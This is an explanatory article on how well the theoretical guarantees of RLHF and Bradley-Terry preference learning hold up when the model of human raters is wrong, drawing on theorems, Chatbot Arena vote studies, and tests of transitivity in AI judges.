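# How much do preference learning guarantees survive a wrong model of the human?

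## What do preference learning guarantees promise, and what do they assume?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. A person picks one of two options, and from many such picks an algorithm estimates a score for every option. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that most systems still use. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

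RLHF is now one step in a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF is used for much of what is hard to check, such as tone, style and subtle preferences.

Theorists have proved that, with enough comparisons, methods of this kind perform almost as well as if they had been given people's preferences from the start. Every such proof assumes a mathematical model of the person making the comparisons.

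### From rewards to choices

A reward function r gives each outcome a number standing for how good it is. For a language model the outcome is a response y to a prompt x, so the reward is r(x, y). Nobody observes this number. The learner sees only choices, and it needs a feedback model, an assumed rule by which a person's reward function produces those choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

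P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( b · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and b is the choice sharpness. Suppose two responses have rewards 2 and 1. With b = 1, a rater picks the better one with probability σ(1), about 73%. With b = 3 the probability is 95%, and with b = 0.1 it is 52%. Most papers set b to 1 and leave it out of the formula.

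*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that responses are scored with noise. If the scored difference between two responses follows a logistic distribution centred on the true reward gap, with scale 1, the preference probabilities match Bradley-Terry exactly with b = 1. For other values of b, the scale is 1/b. A different noise distribution would give a different probability curve.

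Even when the model is right, comparisons don't fully determine r. Adding 10 to every reward changes no choice probability, so only differences in reward are identifiable, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Doubling every reward and halving the sharpness b also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data can't show whether a rater cares a lot but chooses noisily or cares a little and chooses carefully.

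### Fitting a reward function

The most common way to recover r is maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose raters compare the same two responses 100 times and y₁ wins 73 times. With b = 1, the maximum-likelihood reward gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If y₁ wins all 100 times, no finite gap is best, because a larger one always fits better. This is one reason theorems assume that rewards are bounded.

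With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the candidate reward function whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the choices. KL(p‖q) measures how badly a probability distribution q predicts data drawn from p. It is the average of log(p/q) over data from p, and it is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For example, if y₁ really wins 73% of the time and a model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.11 per comparison. When the true reward function is a candidate and the feedback model is right, the true reward function has a divergence of zero. When either condition fails, some candidate generally still has the smallest divergence, and the learner ends up with this best-fitting wrong model.

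A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate instead of a single best guess. Its probabilities before any feedback are called the prior. To get the posterior, the learner multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed choices under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, one in which y₁ is better by 1 and one in which y₂ is better by 1. Each win for y₁ multiplies the odds of the first candidate by σ(1)/σ(−1) = e ≈ 2.72. Once y₁ has three more wins than losses, the first candidate has a posterior probability of 95%.

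Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, turns these probabilities into behaviour with a loop:

1. Draw one reward function at random from the posterior.
2. Act as if it were true, for instance by showing the response it scores highest.
3. Observe the feedback, update the posterior, and go back to step 1.

In posterior sampling, the draws vary from round to round while the posterior is wide, so the learner tries different things. As the posterior narrows, exploration fades without a preset schedule. The standard bounds for this method average over cases drawn from the learner's prior, so the prior is also an assumption.

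Theorists score such a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. A learner that loses 0.1 in every round has regret proportional to the number of rounds T. A good learner's regret grows more slowly. After a million rounds, regret of √T is 1,000 and regret of log T is about 14. In both cases the average loss per round goes to zero.

### The two stages of RLHF

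RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have already tuned on written demonstrations. In the first stage they fit a reward model to human comparisons by maximum likelihood. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. In the second stage they adjust the policy, meaning the language model viewed as a rule that gives each prompt a distribution over responses, so as to maximise

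average learned reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the reference policy it started from, and λ is the KL penalty weight. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT project of 2022, which set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the second stage. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to wander can find responses that it overrates.

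The best policy for this objective has a closed form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) starts from this result. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π₀ and differ in reward by 1. The trained policy gives the better of the two with probability 52% at λ = 10, 73% at λ = 1, and 98% at λ = 0.25. The arithmetic is the same as for the rater's choices, with 1/λ in place of b. Papers confusingly use the letter β for either the sharpness b, which is a fact (or a guess) about the rater, or λ, which the developer chooses.

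Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the closed form to write the reward as λ · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It then puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the extra term cancels, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi identify two approximations in ordinary RLHF, which turns pairwise comparisons into scores for single responses and applies the reward model to responses unlike those in its training data. DPO avoids the second approximation because it has no separate reward model, but it still makes the first.

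### A guarantee for a fixed dataset

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves an early theorem for RLHF. The setting is offline, meaning that the learner gets n comparisons and cannot ask for more. The theorem assumes that the true reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ⋆ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features and θ⋆ is an unknown list of weights. In a language model, φ would be the input to the last layer. The theorem also assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1.

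The algorithm first finds the maximum-likelihood weights. It then collects every set of weights close enough to these to remain plausible, scores each policy by the least favourable set, and returns the policy whose score is highest. Zhu and colleagues call this pessimistic maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true reward of the returned policy falls short of the best policy's by at most

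C · √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + κB² ] · ‖ (Σ + κI)^(−1/2) · ( E[φ(x, π⋆(x))] − v ) ‖

C is a universal constant and π⋆ is the best policy. B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, and L, which enters through γ, is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors. Σ is the average, over the dataset, of the outer products of feature differences between compared responses, so it shows which directions the comparisons covered. I is the identity matrix, and κ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse well defined (the paper calls it λ, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty). The vector v is a fixed reference point that can be chosen freely because only differences matter. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward gaps. The paper's proof gives it as 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)), though the lemma itself has LB in place of 2LB.

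The final factor measures coverage. It is large when the best policy gives responses whose features are rarely compared in the dataset. If this factor stays bounded and κ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the bound falls as 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. But the constants grow quickly with LB, the ceiling on rewards. If LB goes from 1 to 5, keeping the square root at the same value takes more than five million times as many comparisons. When the rewards of two responses are that far apart, almost every choice between them goes the same way and carries almost no information about the size of the gap.

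The proof uses the Bradley-Terry assumption in one step. At the true weights, the slope of the log-likelihood is an average of n terms. Each term is a feature difference multiplied by the observed choice (1 or 0) minus its Bradley-Terry probability. If raters follow the model, every term has mean zero, so the terms largely cancel and the fitted weights cannot be far from θ⋆ in the directions the data covers. If raters instead pick the better response 65% of the time where the model predicts 73%, the difference between choice and probability has mean −0.08, and more data does not remove it.

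Even when every assumption holds, the obvious method of maximising the maximum-likelihood reward can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this method loses at least 0.1 on average, however large n is, while the pessimistic version converges. The failure comes from poor coverage, since an option that raters rarely compared can get a high score by luck. The theorem also does not apply to real reward models, whose features change during training. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with a term that does not vanish as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

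### A guarantee for a learner that keeps asking

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study the online case, in which the learner collects new comparisons as it goes. In each round their algorithm receives a prompt and draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy π₀. A rater picks between them. The algorithm refits the reward function to all the data so far by maximum likelihood, and adopts the best KL-penalised policy for that fit. It is "greedy" because it uses the current estimate as it stands, with no bonus for exploring and no pessimism. With probability at least 1 − δ,

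Regret(T) = O( exp(1/λ) · D · log(N·T/δ) )

where T is the number of rounds and N the number of candidate reward functions, all with values between 0 and 1. D is the eluder dimension, which measures how long candidates that agree on past comparisons can go on disagreeing about new ones. The O hides a constant.

The KL penalty lets regret grow as log T, much more slowly than the √T typical of ordinary bandit problems. Under the penalty, the reward lost in a round is at most proportional to the square of the error in the fitted rewards, so the loss shrinks faster than the error. The penalty also makes greedy learning safe, because every policy that could be optimal gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/λ) of its probability under π₀. The learner therefore never stops sampling any response that π₀ would produce.

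The proof uses the Bradley-Terry model to get from choices to rewards. Maximum likelihood first yields fitted choice probabilities close to the true ones. The proof then inverts the logistic function to turn these probabilities into reward gaps. Because the gaps lie between −1 and 1, where the logistic curve's slope is at least about 0.2, a small error in a probability becomes an error at most about five times as large in the gap. If raters' choices follow some other curve, the inversion gives the wrong gaps.

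The guarantee is narrower than the headline rate suggests. It bounds regret relative to the best policy under the KL penalty, which may fall well short of what raters would most like, whereas Zhu and colleagues compare with the best policy overall. In the detailed proof, the rate is also multiplied by exp(2/λ), about 485 million at λ = 0.1, and Wu and colleagues do not know whether a better analysis could remove this factor. In their simulations, greedy sampling performs about as well as more elaborate methods, but the problems have only six actions and the assumed models generate the choices. A follow-up, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), attempts to remove the dependence on D but still assumes the Bradley-Terry model for comparison data.

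Some guarantees do without that assumption. Wu and colleagues also prove a log T bound for raters whose choice probabilities can take any value for each pair of responses, and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) works with another class of preferences wider than Bradley-Terry. But without a reward function there is no "best" response to aim for, so the target becomes an equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats in comparisons. The true choice probabilities must still be among the learner's candidates.

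### What the theorems take for granted

The claim that RLHF gives people what they want depends on five assumptions. Some are explicit conditions in the theorems, and others are part of how the problem is set up.

- The true reward function is among the candidates. Theorists call this realisability. Both proofs use the fact that the maximum-likelihood fit explains the data at least as well as the truth does, and that is certain only if the truth was in the running.
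- The feedback model is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what Bradley-Terry packs in: transitive preferences, a single scalar reward, probabilities that depend only on the difference in reward, and independent comparisons. These are strong demands. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. How far real raters depart from this is an empirical matter.
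- The comparisons cover the relevant responses. What counts as relevant depends on the method. Raheja and Pochhi restate a result that DPO and similar offline methods need data covering the responses of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the best one.
- One reward function describes all raters. Nothing in θ⋆ refers to who is choosing, so the learner handles disagreement between two people as noise in a single set of preferences.
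- Choices reflect what raters want. Neither theorem states this, because in the mathematics the true reward is simply whatever generates the choices. Lambert gives reasons for doubt: the way an interface displays options influences the choice, and preferences can shift while a rater labels a long run of examples. If raters reward a confident tone that they would not endorse on reflection, the theorem can hold perfectly and the system will learn to sound confident.

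### Wrong prior, wrong feedback model, or too few candidates

A learner is misspecified when the true process lies outside its model, or when its prior differs from the true distribution of cases. Its prior, feedback model or class of reward functions can be wrong, and the consequences are quite different for each.

The prior can be wrong without ruining the result. The earlier learner has two candidates, one favouring y₁ by 1 and the other favouring y₂ by 1. If y₁ is better but the learner starts at nine to one against it, each extra win for y₁ multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.72, so a lead of three wins makes the true candidate the more probable one. The learner loses some reward before then, but the data correct the mistake as long as the prior gave the true candidate a probability above zero.

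More data does not correct the errors caused by a wrong feedback model. Suppose the true sharpness is 0.5 but the learner assumes 1. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1, raters pick the better one 62% of the time, and the learner's estimate of the gap converges to 0.5 as data accumulates. This error is mild because it preserves the ranking, but it is hard to notice because the fitted model correctly predicts how often raters pick each response. It still changes the policy, since halving every reward has the same effect in the second stage of RLHF as doubling λ. The distortion is worse if sharpness varies with the subject. If raters spot spelling mistakes reliably but medical errors only occasionally, a learner that assumes a single b will overestimate how much they care about spelling relative to medical accuracy.

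The feedback model can also be right while the reward class is too small. Suppose raters care about accuracy and brevity, but every candidate reward function depends on length alone. The best fit then gives length credit for whatever part of accuracy correlates with it in the data, and misjudges responses where that correlation fails. *Mind the Gap* (2026) assumes separately that Bradley-Terry holds and that the true reward is in the class, and proves that under both assumptions a term for unavoidable misfit disappears from its bounds. In DPO, the limits of the class are easy to overlook because the policy also serves as the reward model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that if the set of policies is restricted, it may contain no policy that represents the true reward.

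A bigger network can help when the class of reward functions is too small, but no reward function, however flexible, can represent cyclic preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of one number to each response reproduces the pattern.

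## How far do real raters depart from the assumed model?

Cycles of this kind turn up in almost any large set of noisy choices, so finding one proves little. A rater who cannot tell three responses apart and picks at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of the three comparisons are cycles. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues more generally that variable choices need not be irrational. Someone may have one fixed ordering and make occasional errors, or have several orderings and use a different one each time. A useful test therefore has to measure how often each option wins.

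### What a single score per option implies

Take again the raters who pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Three conditions, from weakest to strictest, limit how often they can pick A over C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 73%, the larger of the other two probabilities.
- Bradley-Terry, as before, requires 88%, because log-odds add up along the chain.

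Strong stochastic transitivity is worth testing because it does not depend on the logistic curve. Suppose each option has a fixed score s, and a rater adds independent noise from one common distribution to both scores and picks the higher total. Then

P(i preferred to j) = F(s_i − s_j)

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses this form to define a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A has the highest score and C the lowest. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is larger than either, and F turns a larger gap into a larger probability. The argument never uses the shape of F. If choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, swapping the logistic curve for another one won't help.

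The noise must come from the same distribution for every option. For example, suppose three six-sided dice have the faces 2, 4, 9; 1, 6, 8; and 3, 5, 7, with each number appearing twice. All three average 5 and the rolls are independent, yet the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Correlated noise can also break the rule, and human votes show signs of it.

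### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

Tests of how well Bradley-Terry fits human preference data still seem rare. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the single score Bradley-Terry gives each chatbot predicts votes between related chatbots as accurately as votes between unrelated ones. It uses 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

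Real raters depart from Bradley-Terry when they compare related models. Between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning are 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicts (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The factor is 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same opponents imply 60.3%.

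Correlated noise would explain this. Related models write alike, so a voter's reaction to their shared style affects both answers and cancels out when the two are compared. If noise is normally distributed and uncorrelated between unrelated models, a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of about 0.47 between versions. Differences in voters' tastes could produce the same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations.

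The departure is modest. Counting ties lowers the factor for versions to 1.21, and correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard. Models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry, and did worse on unseen pairs of chatbots. So cycles between chatbots look unimportant on Arena, although averaging over many prompts could hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt.

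A reward model scores individual answers, so these results do not transfer to it directly. But RLHF often compares two samples from the same policy, and such samples are closely related. In an older dataset of human judgments on summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a factor of 1.17 for same-policy pairs, though the effect did not appear in the training portion alone. They consider the question open.

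They also cite a second 2026 test, by Xing, which likewise finds that Arena votes violate the one-score rule. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of fit and warns that a model's guarantees cannot be trusted if the data violate its assumptions. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests assume transitivity, so failing to reject it may only mean there was too little data. Toyoda's test starts by assuming intransitivity instead, so it can provide positive evidence for transitivity. So far it has been run only on simulated data with 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, whereas Arena voters judge each prompt once.

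### Disagreement, length and position

Some of what Bradley-Terry treats as noise is disagreement. The Moral Machine experiment asked the public which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits the votes with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which lets each vote come from one of several orderings. The fit attributes 59% of votes to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protects doctors and executives at their expense, and 15% to a third. Because the mixture assigns orderings to votes rather than voters, it cannot show whether people disagree with each other or waver individually. Moral dilemmas probably also divide people more than most chatbot answers do.

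Disagreement among raters can create cycles even if each rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three responses ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated random mixtures of the six possible orderings, rather than measuring real raters, and found that about 6% produce a majority cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also uses artificial cycles, testing a method for learning cyclic preferences on cycles made by judging each pair of responses on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

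There is less evidence about how length and position affect human raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, but gives no data. Arena's operators adjust their scores for length and formatting. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes are less decisive when two answers differ a lot in length, but this finding is about how consistent voters are, not which answer they favour.

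Researchers often shuffle the order of the options so that a rater's habit of picking the left one favours neither response. Shuffling removes the average bias, but the habit still distorts the curve relating the difference in quality to the probability of winning. If a rater picks the left option regardless of content 10% of the time, even a much better response wins at most 95% of its comparisons.

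### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Most methods assume that raters comparing two clips of behaviour, such as a robot's, prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. If every step has a reward of −1, a clip of two steps towards a goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, but most people would prefer the first.

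Their alternative uses the regret of the clip, meaning the reward that its moves give up compared with the best possible moves. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given state. The chance of preferring clip 1 is then σ(regret₂ − regret₁). In the example, the steps towards the goal have a regret of 0 and the steps away have a regret of 4.

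To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, then asked them to choose between pairs of short clips. After attention and comprehension checks, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave the observed choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward. Regret fits better but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

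The choice between these models matters, even though they differ little in fit. If raters compare clips by total reward, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But it changes a reward of −1 per step to +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the destination forever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while unlimited comparisons based on total reward may not.

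Which model fits best also depends on how researchers collect the preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that displaying either total reward or regret next to the clips shifted people's choices towards that statistic, and so did training people to compute it. Even replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards total reward, though that comparison had only nine people per group. Without intervention, people's choices were closer to regret than to total reward.

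Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two models largely coincide for chatbots that give single responses. The difference matters when people rate long sequences of actions. They also cite experiments in which raters overrode their own judgment because they thought their answers would train a system. A Bradley-Terry learner would treat these choices as evidence of what the rater likes.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

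The regret model assumes that people imagine the agent acting perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that they imagine what they believe the trained agent will do. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better route for an excellent driver, but a rater who doubts the agent's driving may sensibly prefer a longer route away from the cliff.

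In their model, the probability of preferring clip 1 is

σ( α · [ΣA(clip 1) − ΣA(clip 2)] )

where α is the choice sharpness. A is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The rater works out A from the policy they imagine the agent will follow, and the sum runs over the actions in the clip, with later ones discounted.

To test whether beliefs matter, the researchers asked 259 people to each compare 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Before this, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015).

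The effect is small, and neither video group differed significantly from the group without a video. Quality checks removed 113 participants, and the analysis used 46 people per group and only their highest-confidence answers. A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general. The researchers asked participants what the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's answers as less favourable to the car. This supports the researchers' interpretation but doesn't rule out general caution.

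Dandekar and colleagues also bound the damage from a mistaken belief. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, then

J(resulting policy) ≥ J(best achievable policy) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the expected total reward and γ is the discount factor, the weight on reward one step later. "Best achievable" means the best policy that any labelling of the same pairs could produce. With γ = 0.9, an error of δ = 0.5 reduces J by at most 5. This is because the error can change the preferred action in a state only if the two actions differ in value by less than δ, so each visit to that state loses at most δ.

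The theorem assumes noiseless preferences over single steps, a separate policy entry for every state, and training that satisfies every preference. Its proof also assumes that the ideal belief gives the true value of each action, which the definition does not guarantee. When there are several errors, the paper keeps the same bound on the loss and uses the largest δ. But a rater can overrate one action and underrate another in the same state, so the argument only proves a bound twice as large.

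In a simulated grid with cliffs, results were usually best when raters had accurate beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. When it did so half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for raters who assumed perfect control. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control did better, with a return of 3.1 against 1.5 for raters with the accurate belief.

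### AI models as judges

AI models now supply much of the feedback, and their failures may differ from those of humans. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports intransitive choices in 10.8% of cases for the small model Llama-3-8B, though noise alone could cause them. Earlier studies cited by Bakshi and colleagues found that model judges also favour particular positions and lengths. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) found that even minor changes in presentation can produce very different choices. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found that models judging long answers are vulnerable to adversarial edits that leave an answer's meaning unchanged.

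Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, which allows stronger tests. In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared jokes, people in Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items per task. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings. For every triple of items A, B and C, the researchers measured how far the probability of picking A over C fell short of the larger of the probabilities of picking A over B and B over C, then averaged these shortfalls.

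Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted an increasing curve that predicts each win rate from the difference between the two options' Borda scores (an option's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins). They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and the excess persisted when wording and order were held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

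The size of the violation varies widely. The average excess was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas and a detectable but negligible 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The test is also slightly less general than it seems, because differences in Borda score are a good substitute for differences in the underlying score only if the scores are not too spread out.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent orderings and draws on a different one each time. In most cases, a mixture of orderings predicts unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering. On factual questions, the extra orderings seem to reflect confusion more than values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. The mixture cannot be the whole explanation, because for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas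 the fitted mixture has just one ordering, and the model still violates strong stochastic transitivity about 3 percentage points more often than noise would predict.

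## What does the learner converge to when no reward function explains the feedback?

A Bradley-Terry learner returns a reward function for any set of choices, even if the raters or AI judges violate strong stochastic transitivity. With enough data, it usually returns the reward function that fits the choices best, even though it is wrong. Which reward function fits best depends on how often raters compare each pair of responses, so two datasets from the same people can produce different rankings.

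### How a posterior settles on a wrong model

Suppose raters prefer y₁ to y₂ 60% of the time, and the learner considers only two candidates. The first predicts that y₁ wins 80% of comparisons, and the second predicts 20%. Both are wrong, but the first is closer. Each win for y₁ multiplies the first candidate's odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each loss divides them by 4. After 30 wins and 20 losses, its odds have grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

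In general, each comparison changes the log-odds between two candidates, on average, by the difference between their KL divergences from the true process. Here the divergences are 0.10 and 0.38, so the log-odds favoring the first candidate grow by about 0.28 per comparison. The second candidate's probability therefore falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

This is an old result for simple models. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, trace it back to work by Berk in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended it to very large classes of candidates, such as all curves of a certain smoothness. Their theorem has two main conditions, stated in terms of a distance ε that shrinks as the number of observations n grows:

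- The prior gives a probability of at least exp(−Lnε²), for some constant L, to candidates that fit almost as well as the best one. "Almost" means roughly that their divergence is within ε² of the minimum.
- The class is not too rich. At any distance greater than ε from the best candidate, about exp(nε²) groups are enough to cover the alternatives, and the data can tell each group apart from the best candidate.

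The total posterior probability of candidates further than a constant times ε from the best one then goes to zero. The first condition alone is not enough. Ramamoorthi and colleagues construct a case in which the prior puts some probability on candidates arbitrarily close to the best one, yet the posterior does not concentrate near it.

Sometimes the best-fitting wrong model still gives the correct estimate. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true curve.

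When two candidates fit equally badly, the posterior can become certain of either. Suppose raters split evenly between y₁ and y₂, and the learner has the same two candidates as before. After 10,000 comparisons, there is about a one in three chance that one response leads by at least 100 wins. The posterior odds are then at least 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) to one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) describe a coin-tossing version of this example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

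A wrong model also slows learning. If raters prefer y₁ 60% of the time, the worse candidate has a 10% chance of being tied or ahead after 50 comparisons. If the better candidate were exactly right, that chance would be about two in a million (the paper reports two in 100,000).

### Credible intervals around the wrong value

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. When the model is right and the sample is large, it also contains the true value about 95% of the time. This follows from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the same variance as that estimate.

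Under a wrong model the two variances can differ. Bochkina (2022) reviews the theory in *Bernstein-von Mises Theorem and Misspecified Models*. In large samples,

posterior variance ≈ D⁻¹, but variance of the estimate ≈ D⁻¹ V D⁻¹

D is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit, and V is the variance of its slope there. If the model is right, D equals V and the two variances agree.

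For example, 100 people each judge the same two responses ten times, and 73 of them always pick y₁ while 27 always pick y₂. A Bradley-Terry learner treats the 1,000 choices as independent and estimates the reward gap with a standard deviation of 0.07. But there are only 100 independent opinions, so V is ten times D and the real standard deviation is 0.23. The learner's 95% interval would contain the best-fitting gap only about 46% of the time.

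Correcting the width does not help if the best-fitting value is itself misleading, because the interval shrinks around that value as data accumulates.

A newer theorem has conditions that suit preference learning. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) replaces the usual smoothness conditions with convexity. The linear Bradley-Terry model, with reward θ · φ(x, y), meets the main ones:

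- The log-likelihood must be concave in θ. The loss on one comparison is log(1 + exp(−θ · Δφ)), where Δφ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. This loss is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave.
- The prior must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. A normal prior qualifies, and so does a uniform prior over a box.
- The expected loss must curve upwards in every direction at the best fit. It does if the compared pairs differ in every direction of feature space.

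Bounded features take care of a remaining condition on the variance of the slope.

However, Brunel assumes that some θ in the model family generated the data. In the theorem's "misspecified" case, the prior rules out that θ. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2, but the prior allows only gaps between −1 and 1. The posterior then concentrates just below 1. After 1,000 comparisons it typically lies about 0.007 below 1, whereas a posterior centred on a true gap of 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.07, so the learner is ten times as certain even though its estimate is half the true gap.

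No value of θ generates cyclic feedback, so Brunel's theorem, as stated, does not cover it. Most of the proof seems to require only convexity, so an extension looks feasible. The older theorems in Bochkina's review should already cover cyclic feedback, because the logistic likelihood is smooth. They also require independent comparisons and a unique best fit.

### When the posterior is slow to settle

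These theorems describe what a learner converges to with unlimited data, but a misspecified learner can behave badly for a long time before it gets there. Grünwald and van Ommen ran Bayesian linear regressions with up to 50 input variables, only four of which affected the outcome. In about half of the data points, the inputs and the outcome were all exactly zero. In the rest, the outcome included random noise. The models wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but they could still represent the correct regression line, which was also the best fit by KL divergence.

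The squared prediction error was around three times that of the best model until about 100 data points, even though the zero points lie exactly on the correct line. The posterior also favoured models with too many variables. It eventually recovered, but much later with 100 available variables than with 50. When the noise assumption was true, the extra variables made almost no difference.

A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its candidate models. An average of several bad models can match the distribution of the data better than the best single model does. The posterior can then stay spread over the bad models, even though their estimates of the regression line are poor. This cannot happen if the class already contains every mixture of its members.

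A mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not be a Bradley-Terry model. For example, suppose two reward functions are mixed with equal weight. In the first, A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and B's equals C's. In the second, A's reward equals B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. In the mixture, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. A single reward function that matched the first two figures would give 83% for the third.

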